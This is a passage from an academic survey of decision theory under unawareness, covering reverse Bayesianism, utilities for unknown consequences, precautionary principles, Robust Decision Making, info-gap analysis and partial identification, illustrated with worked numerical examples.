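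### Afonso's impossibility result

Pedro Afonso's entry in the same competition gives up on expected value from the start. Its use depends on theorems that assume or derive a single probability function, so Afonso (2026), in *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, asks what a rule for sets of functions should look like if it doesn't begin with utilities. The rule may randomise, and Afonso wants it to satisfy three principles:

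- The agent's choice depends only on the set of probability functions linking her actions to outcomes.
- If two actions swap consequences, the probabilities with which she chooses them swap as well.
- Given the choice, she would rather decide in her usual way than let someone with a different way of deciding do it for her. Afonso calls this reflective stability.

No rule can satisfy all three principles. The proof needs only two actions and one event, such as two treatments and a patient's recovery. On the agent's first probability function, treatment A certainly works and B certainly fails, and on the second the reverse is true. Swapping the treatments leaves the set of functions unchanged, so the first two principles require the agent to choose each treatment with a probability of 50 per cent.

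Afonso then lets her choose who will decide. In the first case, the alternative is someone who picks A 75 per cent of the time. In the second, a coin is tossed first. If it lands heads, someone picks a treatment as before. If it lands tails, the patient recovers on the first function and doesn't on the second, whatever anyone does. The alternative in this case is someone who always picks B.

| Who decides | Chance of recovery on function 1 | Chance of recovery on function 2 |
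|---|---|---|
| No coin: the agent | 50% | 50% |
| No coin: someone who picks A 75% of the time | 75% | 25% |
| With coin: the agent | 75% | 25% |
| With coin: someone who always picks B | 50% | 50% |

Reflective stability requires her to keep the decision in both cases, which means choosing 50 and 50 over 75 and 25 in the first and the reverse in the second. But the available consequences are the same in both cases, so the first two principles require the same choice.

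Maximin and minimax regret fail in different cases. A maximin agent who wants the patient to recover would take 50 and 50 every time, so in the second case she would hand the decision over. The toss adds a background prospect that favours the first function, and always picking B balances it. An agent using minimax regret fails in the first case. She would rather toss a coin to settle who decides, because the smaller menu changes what she compares each option with. The contradiction doesn't arise for someone with a single function that makes both treatments equally likely to work. All four rows then give a 50 per cent chance, and Afonso's third principle requires nothing when handing over the decision has the same consequences as keeping it.

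Afonso leaves open which assumption is wrong. Perhaps reflective stability should treat some different behaviors as equivalent. Perhaps whatever replaces utilities should come from the structure of minds rather than from theorems about rational choice. It may make no sense to be unaware of a simple yes-or-no fact in the way the example requires, or there may be no right way to act with beliefs like these.

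The maximality rule suggests another way out, since it permits both 75/25 and 50/50. An agent can therefore keep the decision in both cases without breaking the rule. But she would then be treating two identical sets of prospects differently because one of them comes from her own way of deciding, which the first principle forbids. She could also let a plan she made before the toss bind her and pick B after heads, but her choice would then depend on what would have happened after tails, which also breaks the first principle.

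## Formal models of an agent that knows its model is incomplete

In Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising probabilities, evidence rules out some possibilities, and the remaining ones share the probability in proportion to what they had before. This doesn't help an agent who discovers a possibility that her model left out, because that possibility never had a probability. Economists and philosophers have therefore built models of agents whose lists of possibilities can grow. In some of these models, the agent also expects her list to grow and takes that into account when she chooses.

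### Making room for a discovery

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed running the elimination backwards. Suppose an agent gives two possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. She then discovers a third and decides that it deserves 0.10. The old possibilities share the remaining 0.90 in the same proportions as before:

0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54

0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36

The first is still one and a half times as likely as the second. If she later rules out the third, ordinary updating divides the other two probabilities by 0.90 and returns them to 0.6 and 0.4, which explains the name. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the third should get, so she has to choose the 0.10 on some other basis.

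In this model, a state specifies what consequence each act would have, so two acts with two possible consequences make 2² = 4 states. Adding a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, and some probability moves from the four old states to the five new ones. Adding a third act instead splits each of the four old states in two, and the probabilities of the two parts add up to that of the old state.

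People who already know of an act and a consequence can also discover a link between them. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not realising that the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the water. In the model, such a link starts with a probability of zero, which ordinary updating can never raise. Reverse Bayesianism can raise it by lowering the probabilities of everything the doctors had thought possible by the same proportion.

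The rule is attractive because it lets people keep most of what they know. A tenant might think noisy neighbours are twice as likely as quiet ones and then realise that the landlord could sell the flat. She has no obvious reason to change her mind about the neighbours.

### Discoveries that change the old comparison

Sometimes there is such a reason. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples, a man's partner tells him she is working late, and he then sees her going into his best friend's house. He concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which hadn't occurred to him. He should now think an affair less likely, relative to an innocent friendship, than he did before.

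Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the visit he gave an affair a probability of 0.1 and friendship 0.9. He thought such a visit had a 50 per cent chance if they were having an affair and a 1 per cent chance if they were just friends. The products are 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05 for an affair and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for friendship, so the visit makes an affair 85 per cent likely (0.05 / 0.059). When he thinks of a party, he raises the chance of a visit between friends to 5 per cent. The product for friendship becomes 0.045, and the probability of an affair falls to 53 per cent.

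Steele and Stefánsson's other examples have the same structure. Nineteenth-century physicists had opinions about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed. Special relativity, which none of them had thought of, changed how likely the rival answers seemed. In a third case, someone going to a foreign-language film realises that she will enjoy it less if the language is difficult. She expects the cinema's owner to choose something simple, and she associates simple language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than a comedy. Her realisation only divides the old possibilities more finely, so the rule would fail even if it were limited to discoveries of that kind.

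A defender could reply that "they are having an affair" becomes a different proposition once the man has thought of the party, so no old ratio has changed. Steele and Stefánsson consider this reply ad hoc. It would also make the rule useless when people most need it, because any discovery that mattered would replace the old propositions with new ones that the rule doesn't cover. They accept that the rule may be right in the restricted settings its supporters had in mind. An agent can still use it whenever a discovery doesn't affect how the old possibilities compare.

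De Canson needs no special rule because the account treats all growth in awareness as refinement. A discovery always divides up something the agent had already allowed for, even if she couldn't name it. Suppose she gives two known possibilities probabilities of 0.54 and 0.36, and gives "something else" 0.10. When she discovers a third possibility, she splits the 0.10, and ordinary evidence explains any further change. This fits the surprise party well, because the man always knew that two friends could have some reason to meet but underestimated how likely that was. However, the agent must have given "something else" a sensible probability beforehand, and she also needs to know what it is worth to her.

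### A utility for the unknown

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add a catch-all consequence to their earlier model and give it a utility. Their example is a choice between two medicines for the same condition. One has been in use for some time, and the other did better in trials but may have long-term side effects that nobody has thought of. Each can succeed, fail or lead to "none of the above", so there are nine states, one for each pair of outcomes. In five of them, at least one medicine has an unknown consequence.

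Economists infer people's beliefs and values from their choices between bets, so it must be possible to settle each bet. Nobody can promise to deliver an unknown consequence if both medicines only succeed or fail, but someone can promise "whatever new effect turns up" on the condition that one does. Karni and Vierø prove that promises of this kind are enough for the inference. If an agent's preferences meet their conditions, she chooses as though she had a probability for every state, a utility for every known consequence and one further utility for the unknown. This last utility represents her attitude to the unknown, from fear at low values to excitement at high ones.

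Suppose success is worth 10, failure is worth 0 and the unknown is worth v. The probabilities are again invented.

| Medicine | Success | Failure | Unknown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 6 |
| New | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 7.5 + 0.1v |

The patient should take the new medicine if v is above −15. If v is −20, she would bet on the new medicine being more successful but still take the old one herself. Someone who believed that success and failure were the only possibilities would have no reason to do both. An observer can therefore infer from these two choices that a person is aware of her own unawareness.

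A discovery can also change how much the agent thinks is still unknown. Suppose she begins by assigning probabilities of 0.54 and 0.36 to the two possibilities she knows about and 0.10 to the unknown, and then makes a discovery.

| How much seems to remain unknown | First possibility | Second possibility | The discovery | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than before | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
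| As much as before | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| More than before | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The ratio between the probabilities of the first two possibilities is the same in every row. Karni and Vierø compare the first row to explorers mapping the Earth, who had less left to find after each voyage. The last row is more like the discovery of the structure of DNA, which answered some questions and raised many others. Their theory allows all three responses, so an agent who has just been surprised can't use the theory to work out how many more surprises to expect.

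### How exposed each act is

Some acts are more likely than others to have unknown consequences. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, use the familiar weighted average of values inside and outside the model, but give each act its own probability ξ of a surprise, meaning something the agent's current beliefs can't explain. The value outside the model is v, her best guess at what a surprise would be worth. For a single choice, the value of an act is:

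(1 − ξ) × modelled value + ξ × v

The full rule also includes the discounted value of her later choices, which may improve with what she learns.

Suppose option A has a modelled value of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of a surprise, while option B has a modelled value of 8 and a 2 per cent chance. If v is the expected value of a surprise, A is worth 9 + 0.1v and B is worth 7.84 + 0.02v.

| Value of the unknown (v) | A | B | Better act |
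|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 7.84 | A |
| −14.5 | 7.55 | 7.55 | Tie |
| −20 | 7.00 | 7.44 | B |

The ranking changes only because A is more likely to produce a surprise. If both acts had a 10 per cent chance of a surprise, A would lead by 1.8 whatever the value of v. So an agent who can't say what the surprises might be can still learn something useful by asking which act is more likely to produce them.

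The probability of a surprise matters as much as its severity. Halpern and colleagues use the story of a colonial governor in India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. Local people bred cobras to collect the money, many snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more of them than before. In their model, the governor expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but the bounty actually brings −5. Suppose he had guessed correctly that a surprise would be worth −5 and that only the bounty could cause one. For a single choice, he should still have offered the bounty unless he thought the probability of a surprise, ξ, was above 25 per cent, because the bounty's expected utility is then −1 − 4ξ, which falls to −2 when ξ is 0.25.

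### When unknowns differ in kind

The rule gives every surprise the same value, whichever act causes it. In *Lost in objective translation*, Vierø (2022) drops this assumption. Someone may expect good surprises from using AI in radiology and terrible ones from using it in warfare. Drug companies look for good surprises. Sildenafil was in trials as a treatment for angina when an unexpected side effect led to its main use today, as Viagra.

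If the value of a surprise can depend on the act, A can lose its lead even when A and B are equally likely to bring a surprise. If each has a 10 per cent chance of one, A's lead is 1.8 + 0.1 × (v for A − v for B), so B is better if A's surprises are worse than B's by more than 18.

Vierø also shows how this can make a consistent person look irrational. Two vaccines have identical scientific descriptions, but someone expects a pleasant surprise from the first and an unpleasant surprise from the second. He prefers the first vaccine to none, and none to the second. An observer who records both as "vaccine" will think he contradicts himself. The observer can test whether someone distinguishes between unknowns by offering two acts that match in every known respect and lead to something unknown in the same state. If the person strictly prefers one act, he must expect different things from the two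 unknowns. But the observer can't tell how many kinds of unknown he has in mind, because an unknown of middling value affects his choices in the same way as a lottery between a better unknown and a worse one.

This flexibility is useful for describing people, but it makes the model a poor guide to what they should do. A person who fears a vaccine because of its name meets the model's conditions as well as one who fears a drug because it works by an untested mechanism. An agent that uses different values for different unknowns in a decision needs a reason for the difference, such as one act being much harder to reverse than the other.

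### Finding a value for the unknown

Karni and Vierø recover v from an agent's choices, which helps an economist predict her next one. It doesn't help the agent while she is still deciding, and her fear or excitement may have no good basis.

A conservationist could look at how similar acts turned out. The moth that Australia released against prickly pear in the 1920s eradicated the cactus, but Steele and Stefánsson note that some other biological pest controls in the country ended badly. Suppose she finds records of 50 comparable releases, of which five brought surprises. Four were worth −10 and one was worth −200, for an average of −48, so by Halpern and colleagues' rule she should choose B over A. If nobody had recorded the worst release, the average would be −10 and she should choose A. Averages from records of surprises are likely to be this sensitive to a missing case, because a few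 extreme cases can account for most of the harm.

The act itself may be a better source for a limit on v. If the conservationist can stop a trial early and is sure that this would keep any loss to 10 or less, v can't be below −10. A is then the better choice, and she doesn't need a more precise estimate of v. A release that she can't reverse has no such limit.

DiGiovanni's objection to giving the catch-all a single value also applies to v. If reasonable values range from −30 to 0, the maximality rule permits both A and B. But since the order flips at −14.5, the agent only has to judge whether an unknown consequence would be worse than that on average. Sometimes a limit on the possible damage is enough to settle this.

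### Declining to commit

An agent who expects to discover new options has a reason to put off choosing. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, separates this reason from ordinary uncertainty. For example, Hal wants a new phone in six months. His mother, Avril, will buy it, and he has to give her instructions today. If he is unsure only about future prices, he can write a contingent plan, which specifies a choice for each way things might turn out, such as buying phone x if it costs less than phone y, and otherwise buying y.

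Piermont calls a plan acceptable if the agent is sure she won't later know of something better than what the plan gives her. He proves that a fully aware agent always has an acceptable plan when the number of states is finite. She never needs to pay to keep her options open, because the plan can do everything she would have done by waiting. If Hal suspects that the best phone may be one he has never heard of, he can't put it in the plan. Every plan he can write may then be unacceptable, and he may be willing to pay to delay the choice. In Piermont's model, only an agent who is aware of her own unawareness would refuse every plan.

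An agent who knows he is unaware of some options may still commit to a plan. Hal could believe that there are phones he hasn't heard of and still be sure that he won't hear of a better one within six months. Even if no plan is acceptable, the drawbacks of waiting may outweigh the benefit. If he sees a 20 per cent chance of finding a phone worth 10 more to him than the planned one, keeping the choice open is worth only 2. Outside the model, delay is also weaker evidence of unawareness, since people put off decisions partly because complete plans are tedious to write.

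Piermont adds a case in which telling someone about a good option backfires. Avril wants to hire Hal to write a program and knows of a language that would suit the job better than the ones he knows. If she mentions it, he may realise how much he still has to learn, become more hopeful about his own projects and turn the job down. So Avril keeps quiet, although using the language would benefit them both.

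Over a longer period, an agent may have to revise her plans repeatedly. In *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, Vierø (2021) describes an agent who makes the best plan she can with the consequences she knows about and expects to change it if she discovers more. After changing it, she can still maintain that the old plan was right given what she was aware of at the time. In a market of such agents, asset prices fluctuate more than they would if awareness never grew.

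### Precaution based on past surprises

Piermont's logic allows Hal to believe that there are things he is unaware of, so he can suspect that he has missed something. *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) models an agent who can't reach that belief by deduction. She believes whatever is true in every course of events she considers. Since she is aware of everything in those courses of events, she always believes she has overlooked nothing.

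Grant and Quiggin think she can correct this by induction. She remembers discovering possibilities she had overlooked, and she can't point to a time when she had overlooked none. Other people provide evidence too. In one example, the owner of a firm knows that it may face a lawsuit, and a potential buyer knows that it may have a new business opportunity. Each has noticed a possibility that the other missed, so each has reason to suspect that the other has done the same.

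Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, use this reasoning to defend caution in environmental policy. Their example is a project with a possible hidden hazard. With invented numbers, the project brings a benefit of 10, and its planners know it has a 50 per cent chance of causing a harm of 10, so they expect a net gain of 5. They don't know that there is a 20 per cent chance the site has a different hazard, which would raise the harm from 10 to 100. A study costing 1 would reveal which kind of site it is.

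| Policy | Expected value, given all the facts |
|---|---|
| Approve without a study | −4 |
| Reject without a study | 0 |
| Study, then approve unless it finds the new hazard | 3 |

Planners who trust their model skip the study because they expect to learn nothing from it. Planners who follow Grant and Quiggin's strong precautionary principle avoid any strategy open to bad surprises if they have a secure alternative. They reject the project, and even the study, since they could pay for the study and then have to abandon the project. A modified principle permits a risky strategy if planners can add a fallback that limits the loss. Planners who follow this version carry out the study and get the best result in the table.

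Caution can also be a mistake. If the hidden harm were 60, approving the project without a study would be as good as rejecting it, and if the harm were below 30, it would be better than paying for the study. The planners don't know about the hazard, so they can't do this calculation and have to rely on what happened in similar projects. The argument for caution is therefore only as good as their reasons for thinking that those projects are similar and that most of the surprises in them were bad. That may often be true of projects that disturb an ecosystem, but the history of sildenafil suggests more care in assuming that surprises in drug research are bad.

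The strong principle also requires a secure option, meaning one that isn't open to surprises. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a strong precautionary principle would forbid them all. Grant and Quiggin avoid this objection by applying their principle only where a secure option exists, but many important choices don't have one.

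### Expecting discoveries about solar radiation management

Steele and Stefánsson's main example of anticipated awareness growth is solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Even its supporters admit that current science can't predict all its effects across the globe. Policymakers can't say what they will discover, but experience with other radical technologies gives them reason to expect effects they haven't foreseen. Refusing to use it isn't a secure option either, because the climate would go on warming, and that would bring surprises too.

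Steele and Stefánsson compare a decision model that leaves out awareness growth with one that includes it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that deployment would be worth 100 if it does more good than harm and −150 if it does more harm than good, relative to never deploying. A policymaker is 70 per cent confident that it would do more good. She also thinks there is an even chance that ten years of research would reveal a serious problem nobody has imagined, which would reduce her confidence to 40 per cent. Otherwise it would stay at 70 per cent.

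| Policy | No room for awareness growth | Room for awareness growth |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 25 | −12.5 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |
| Research first, then decide | 25, less the cost of delay | 12.5, less the cost of delay |

In the first column she treats her 70 per cent as settled, so research can only waste time. In the second column she uses the average of the confidence levels she expects to have later, which is 55 per cent. Deploying now then becomes the worst policy, and research becomes the best if the delay reduces the payoff by less than 12.5, because she would deploy only if she found no serious problem.

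Steele and Stefánsson defend this use of the average with a principle they call Awareness Reflection, according to which an agent's present confidence in a proposition should equal the confidence she expects to have in it later, averaged over the ways her awareness might grow. They support it with a Dutch book argument, which shows that someone who breaks the principle will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose her money.

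We can check the argument against the policymaker's case. At 70 per cent confidence, she will pay $70 for a ticket worth $100 if deployment would do more good than harm. She will also accept an even bet that pays her $15 if research reveals a new problem and costs her $15 if it doesn't. If a problem appears, she will sell the ticket for $40, losing $30 on it but winning $15 on the bet. If none appears, she will sell the ticket for the $70 she paid and lose $15 on the bet. Either way, she loses $15 overall. At 55 per cent confidence, she would have paid at most $55 for the ticket, so these trades would not have guaranteed her a loss.

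Awareness Reflection is less demanding than reverse Bayesianism. Suppose an agent gives a possibility a probability of 0.6 and expects a discovery to change it to either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal chances. This satisfies the principle because the average is still 0.6, even though either discovery could change the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. But the principle does limit what an agent can expect. Someone with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 can't be sure that she will soon discover a third possibility and move to 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. If she expects that, she should hold 0.54 and 0.36 now and keep 0.10 for something she can't yet name. An agent who expects to discover new possibilities therefore needs a catch-all, much as de Canson's account requires.

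The principle works less well when the agent doesn't trust the process that will change her mind. If the only people funding research on solar radiation management wanted to stop it, they might reveal many alarming possibilities and no reassuring ones. A policymaker who expected this to lower her confidence shouldn't lower it in advance. She should defer only to a future self who will take into account how the new ideas reached her.

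She also needs a rough idea of how research will change her confidence. If she has no idea whether it will make deployment look better or worse, she can't calculate an average, so she can't use the principle to judge whether 70 per cent is too high. She may be able to infer a direction from past large interventions in nature, but nobody has ever deliberately tried to cool the whole planet. The argument for doing research first also depends on the research revealing the problem in time. Some effects might appear only after years of full-scale deployment, when stopping could be dangerous too.

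## Planning methods tested on many simulated futures

The policymaker weighing solar radiation management needed a rough idea of how research would change her confidence, but agencies that plan for the long run often don't have one. Thorstad's *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives the example of the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which had to reinforce the river wall through central London for the next hundred years. A wall that was too low would expose historic areas to flooding, and one that was too high would waste billions of pounds. Climate models couldn't reliably predict local conditions that far ahead.

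Analysts call it deep uncertainty when the parties don't know or can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the values. Several planning methods deal with it by testing each proposal on many possible futures, instead of looking for the best plan for the most likely future. The aim is a robust plan, which gives acceptable results across a wide range of futures.

### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed Robust Decision Making around the turn of the millennium. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes its purpose as making better decisions, not better predictions. An analysis goes roughly as follows:

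1. The planners choose their goals, list some strategies and build a computer model of how each strategy would turn out.
2. They set a plausible range for each uncertain input, such as rainfall or the cost of energy, and generate hundreds or thousands of combinations. Each combination is one simulated future.
3. The computer runs every strategy in every future.
4. An algorithm looks for the conditions that separate the futures in which a strategy meets its goals from those in which it fails.
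5. The planners revise the strategies in light of those conditions, add new ones, compare the trade-offs and run the analysis again.

Older forms of scenario planning used two to four detailed stories about the future, which people could discuss but which covered very little of what might happen. Planners also commonly forecast the climate or the economy in detail and then choose a plan to suit the forecast. Helgeson points out that this requires probabilities for many conditions that may not matter. If an agency starts from a proposed plan instead, it only has to judge how likely the conditions that would make the plan fail are. But the conditions that matter for one plan may be the wrong ones for comparing it with another, so planners need to repeat the search for such conditions for each serious alternative.

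RAND has used the method for water supply, energy and climate policy. Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019), in a chapter also titled *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describe its use in planning for the Colorado River, where seven American states were looking for ways to make their shared water system less vulnerable.

### A carbon tax in 1,611 futures

In 2000, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two as ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, use the study to explain how the method works. The study's model simulated a varied population of energy users whose choices affected the economy and policy, which then affected their later choices.

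Robalino and Lempert knew some inputs well, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, about 280 parts per million. For others they had only a range, such as 0 to 0.1 for the number describing how strongly economic growth responds to the cost of energy. There were too many combinations to run, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 that would represent the rest. They then found the five inputs that mattered most to the choice, varied those and held the others at their averages. They scored each policy by its regret, which is how much worse it did than the best of the three policies in each future.

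The combined policy could do better than a tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either new technologies offered large savings as more people used them or people learned about the technologies by adopting them. Robalino and Lempert calculated that the combination was preferable if severe climate damage and departures from textbook economic assumptions about learning and economies of scale were each at least moderately likely. A government could use that result without stating either probability precisely, as long as it was confident that neither was small.

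Fixing the less important inputs at their averages could hide a failure that occurs only when one of them is extreme, so the procedure ends by searching the full range of inputs for counterexamples. If the search finds one, the planners can change the policy or the set of futures and start again.

### Info-gap analysis

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap analysis for planners who have a best estimate but no probabilities they trust. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, the main question is how wrong the data and models can be before a decision stops giving an adequate result. The theory also covers whether a decision could benefit from a favourable surprise.

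Formally, the planners need an estimate û of some uncertain quantity u, a minimum acceptable result r*, and a family of regions U(α, û) that grow outwards from the estimate as α increases. If r(d, u) is the result of decision d when the quantity is u, the robustness of d is:

α(d, û) = max {α ≥ 0 : r(d, u) ≥ r* for every u in U(α, û)}

For each decision, the planners widen the region around the estimate until it includes a value that gives an unacceptable result. The most robust decision is the one whose region can grow the most before this happens.

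Suppose a city expects the sea to rise by 0.5 metres. In this invented example, a low wall would cost £2 billion plus £4 billion for each metre of rise, including flood damage. A high wall would cost £5 billion plus £1 billion for each metre, also including flood damage. If the sea rises as expected, the low wall would cost £4 billion and the high wall £5.5 billion.

| Highest acceptable cost | Error the low wall can withstand | Error the high wall can withstand |
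|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 m | Unacceptable at the estimate |
| 5.5 | 0.38 m | 0 m |
| 6 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 8 | 1 m | 2.5 m |

A city that will accept no more than the cost its best estimate predicts has no margin for error in that estimate. The high wall is more robust only if the city can tolerate a cost above 6. At a limit of 8, the low wall is acceptable for any rise up to 1.5 metres and the high wall for any rise up to 3 metres. The high wall is therefore at least as likely to keep the cost within that limit, however probable each rise is.

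That doesn't make it the better choice overall. If the rise is almost certain to be close to half a metre, the low wall saves about 1.5 billion pounds. Info-gap analysis also treats a cost of 8.1 and a cost of 80 alike, since both are over the limit. Thorstad notes that planners may care a great deal about the difference.

### Both methods on the same climate problem

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, applied both methods to alternative paths for greenhouse gas emissions. They modified DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, so that the ocean circulation of the North Atlantic collapses, at great economic cost, if carbon dioxide passes a certain concentration. Policymakers in the model don't know this threshold at the start but can learn about it over time. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision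 theory*, reports that a preprint of the study compared four strategies across 2,662 futures.

The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues also point out that the methods differ in the order of their analysis, their treatment of gains and losses, and their use of imprecise information about probabilities. The order could affect a recommendation because info-gap analysis works outwards from an estimate, while Robust Decision Making usually tests strategies across the whole set of futures and then identifies what the failures have in common. A strategy that fails in a group of futures far from the estimate may therefore look good in info-gap analysis but vulnerable in Robust Decision Making.

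The methods also treat gains and losses differently, which could make a difference. Info-gap analysis keeps protection against bad surprises separate from the chance to benefit from good ones. A regret score combines them, since a strategy scores worse if it misses a large gain that another strategy would have secured. Robust Decision Making can show which policy would be preferable under different assumptions about probabilities, as in the carbon tax study. Info-gap analysis needs only an estimate and a way to measure distance from it.

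McInerney, Lempert and Keller, who developed the modified climate model, define robustness differently, as trading a little expected performance for much better performance in the worst cases. Planners who want this kind of robustness have to say how they calculate expected performance, which brings back some of the probabilities that info-gap analysis leaves out.

The two analyses made similar recommendations, which is mildly reassuring about the choice of method. The agreement is much weaker evidence that the recommended policies are sound, because both analyses used the same climate model, and any mechanism missing from that model was missing from both.

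### Searching near a doubtful estimate

Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in operations research, has campaigned against info-gap analysis since 2006. His main complaint in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* is that the theory tests decisions only near an estimate, even though it is meant for cases in which that estimate may be little better than a guess. If planners know only that the true value is somewhere on a page, they have no reason to check only a small circle in the middle.

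Suppose an uncertain quantity lies between 0 and 100 and the estimate is 50. Plan A is acceptable only from 40 to 60. Plan B is acceptable everywhere except between 55 and 56. The estimate can be wrong by 10 before A fails but only by 5 before B does, so info-gap analysis favours A, even though B is acceptable across 99 per cent of the range and A across only 20 per cent.

Defenders have replied that the true value is probably not far from the estimate. Sniedovich reports that Jim Hall and a co-author wrote in 2009 that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate, and that Hall and another colleague wrote in 2010 that the main assumption is some clustering of values around the estimate. Sniedovich objects that Ben-Haim's own account doesn't include this assumption, and that the assumption conflicts with the claim that the method needs no information about likelihood.

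The reply also needs more than a little clustering. Suppose the errors in the example follow a bell curve centred on 50.

| Standard deviation of the error | Chance that A is acceptable | Chance that B is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| 10 | 68.3% | 96.6% |

Values far from the estimate are less likely in both rows, but A is the safer choice only in the first, so the planners need to know roughly how accurate their estimate is. Info-gap analysis doesn't require this knowledge when one plan is acceptable at every value where the other is, as with the two walls at a limit of 8, but few pairs of plans meet that condition.

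Even the choice of estimate may be hard to defend. In another of the 2011 *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich quotes the philosopher Jan Sprenger as saying that the model behind the estimate may be badly biased and that the way planners measure distance from the estimate can affect the outcome.

Hall and colleagues' study covers four strategies in 2,662 futures, which gives only 10,648 results. A computer could check them all, and Sniedovich sees no reason to search near one estimate in such a small problem. Hall and colleagues answer part of the criticism by presenting both methods as ways to display trade-offs, not as strict rankings. However, Sniedovich points to many publications in which info-gap analysts, including Ben-Haim, rank decisions by robustness.

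### Mechanisms missing from the simulation

Even checking every simulated future would cover only those the model can produce. In the version of DICE that Hall and colleagues started from, the Atlantic circulation couldn't collapse. A million runs across all plausible inputs would not have shown the event that made the study worth doing. The analysis included the collapse because climate scientists already suspected it could happen and McInerney and colleagues wrote it into the program.

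The developers of Robust Decision Making know about this limit. Lempert, Popper and Bankes wrote in 2003 that nobody can determine in advance all the factors that may matter. They expected participants to gather information during the analysis and use it to define new futures and strategies. Mogensen and Thorstad agree that this can reduce unawareness. But they find no clear sign that the method's supporters cite unawareness as a reason to choose robust plans.

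Searching for failures helps most when the simulation produces some. Suppose a planned flood wall fails in futures with heavy rain. An engineer asked to explain why may realise that the wall traps rainwater on the city side, and may then think of adding pumps, which can fail in a power cut. The planners have now found an option and a cause of failure that were missing from the model. But if the model includes the sea and no rain, the wall may succeed in every future. The planners then have no failure to explain, and the perfect score may discourage them from looking further.

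Mogensen and Thorstad mention that there may still be a reason to trust robust plans, because a plan that does well in every future someone has imagined may also be more likely to avoid catastrophe in futures nobody has imagined. They aren't sure whether they accept this argument. Whether it holds seems to depend on why the plan does well. Spare money helps a city recover from many kinds of trouble, including kinds nobody has foreseen. A higher wall protects against the sea but may worsen flooding from trapped rainwater. Counting the simulated futures in which a plan succeeds doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the planners have to look at why it succeeds.

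### Partial identification

Economists have a related method, partial identification, that relies more on data than on simulation. As Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, it uses data and believable assumptions to narrow an unknown quantity to a range when these can't determine a single number.

Suppose 80 per cent of patients received a treatment and 70 per cent of those survived. Researchers want to know what the survival rate would have been if everyone had received it. The treated survivors make up 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, or 56 per cent, of all patients. Nobody knows how the other 20 per cent would have fared with treatment. They could all have died or all have lived, so the rate lies between 56 and 76 per cent. Studying more patients won't narrow this range if a fifth of them still don't get the treatment.

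Further assumptions can narrow the range of possible probabilities. In one of Manski's examples, data on three doctors' patients put the probability of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If researchers believe the true probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, where the ranges overlap. If the groups differ, the narrower range is misleading. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions, but people have less reason to believe them, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

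The planner can then choose by minimax regret. Suppose average patient welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be between 0.5 and 0.7 with treatment A and between 0.4 and 0.9 with treatment B. Choosing A for everyone could fall short by as much as 0.4, and choosing B by as much as 0.3. Manski shows that a planner who can divide the patients should give B to this fraction of them:

(0.9 − 0.5) ÷ [(0.9 − 0.5) + (0.7 − 0.4)] = 0.57

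The largest possible shortfall is then only about 0.17. Most planners would find this attractive because they don't have to pretend to know which treatment is better.

The calculation still depends on listing every possible state. Manski acknowledges that decision theory assumes the planner can do this and does not try to deal with "unknown unknowns". If treatment B has a late side effect that the researchers didn't include in their measure of welfare, the bottom of its range might be 0.1 instead of 0.4. The right fraction to give B would then be 40 per cent, and a planner who had given it to 57 per cent could fall short by about 0.34, twice the maximum originally calculated.

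Climate models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Several dozen groups run their own models, and past temperatures don't show which is best. Many researchers average the predictions. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio proposed in 2021 that policymakers instead treat each credible model as possibly correct and choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. This makes better use of the disagreement between models. But the models in a comparison are usually those whose teams chose to take part, and if every team leaves out the same mechanism, the range of predictions won't reflect it.

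A planner who suspects an omission can adapt Manski's treatment of missing data. If there is a 5 per cent chance of something outside the model, and every possible outcome is worth between 0 and 1, the omitted part can contribute anything from 0 to 0.05 to a plan's expected value. The planner can then check whether that extra uncertainty could change her choice. She needs limits on both the chance of an omission and how good or bad it could be. Manski shows for missing data that if outcomes have no upper or lower limit, the range is uninformative.

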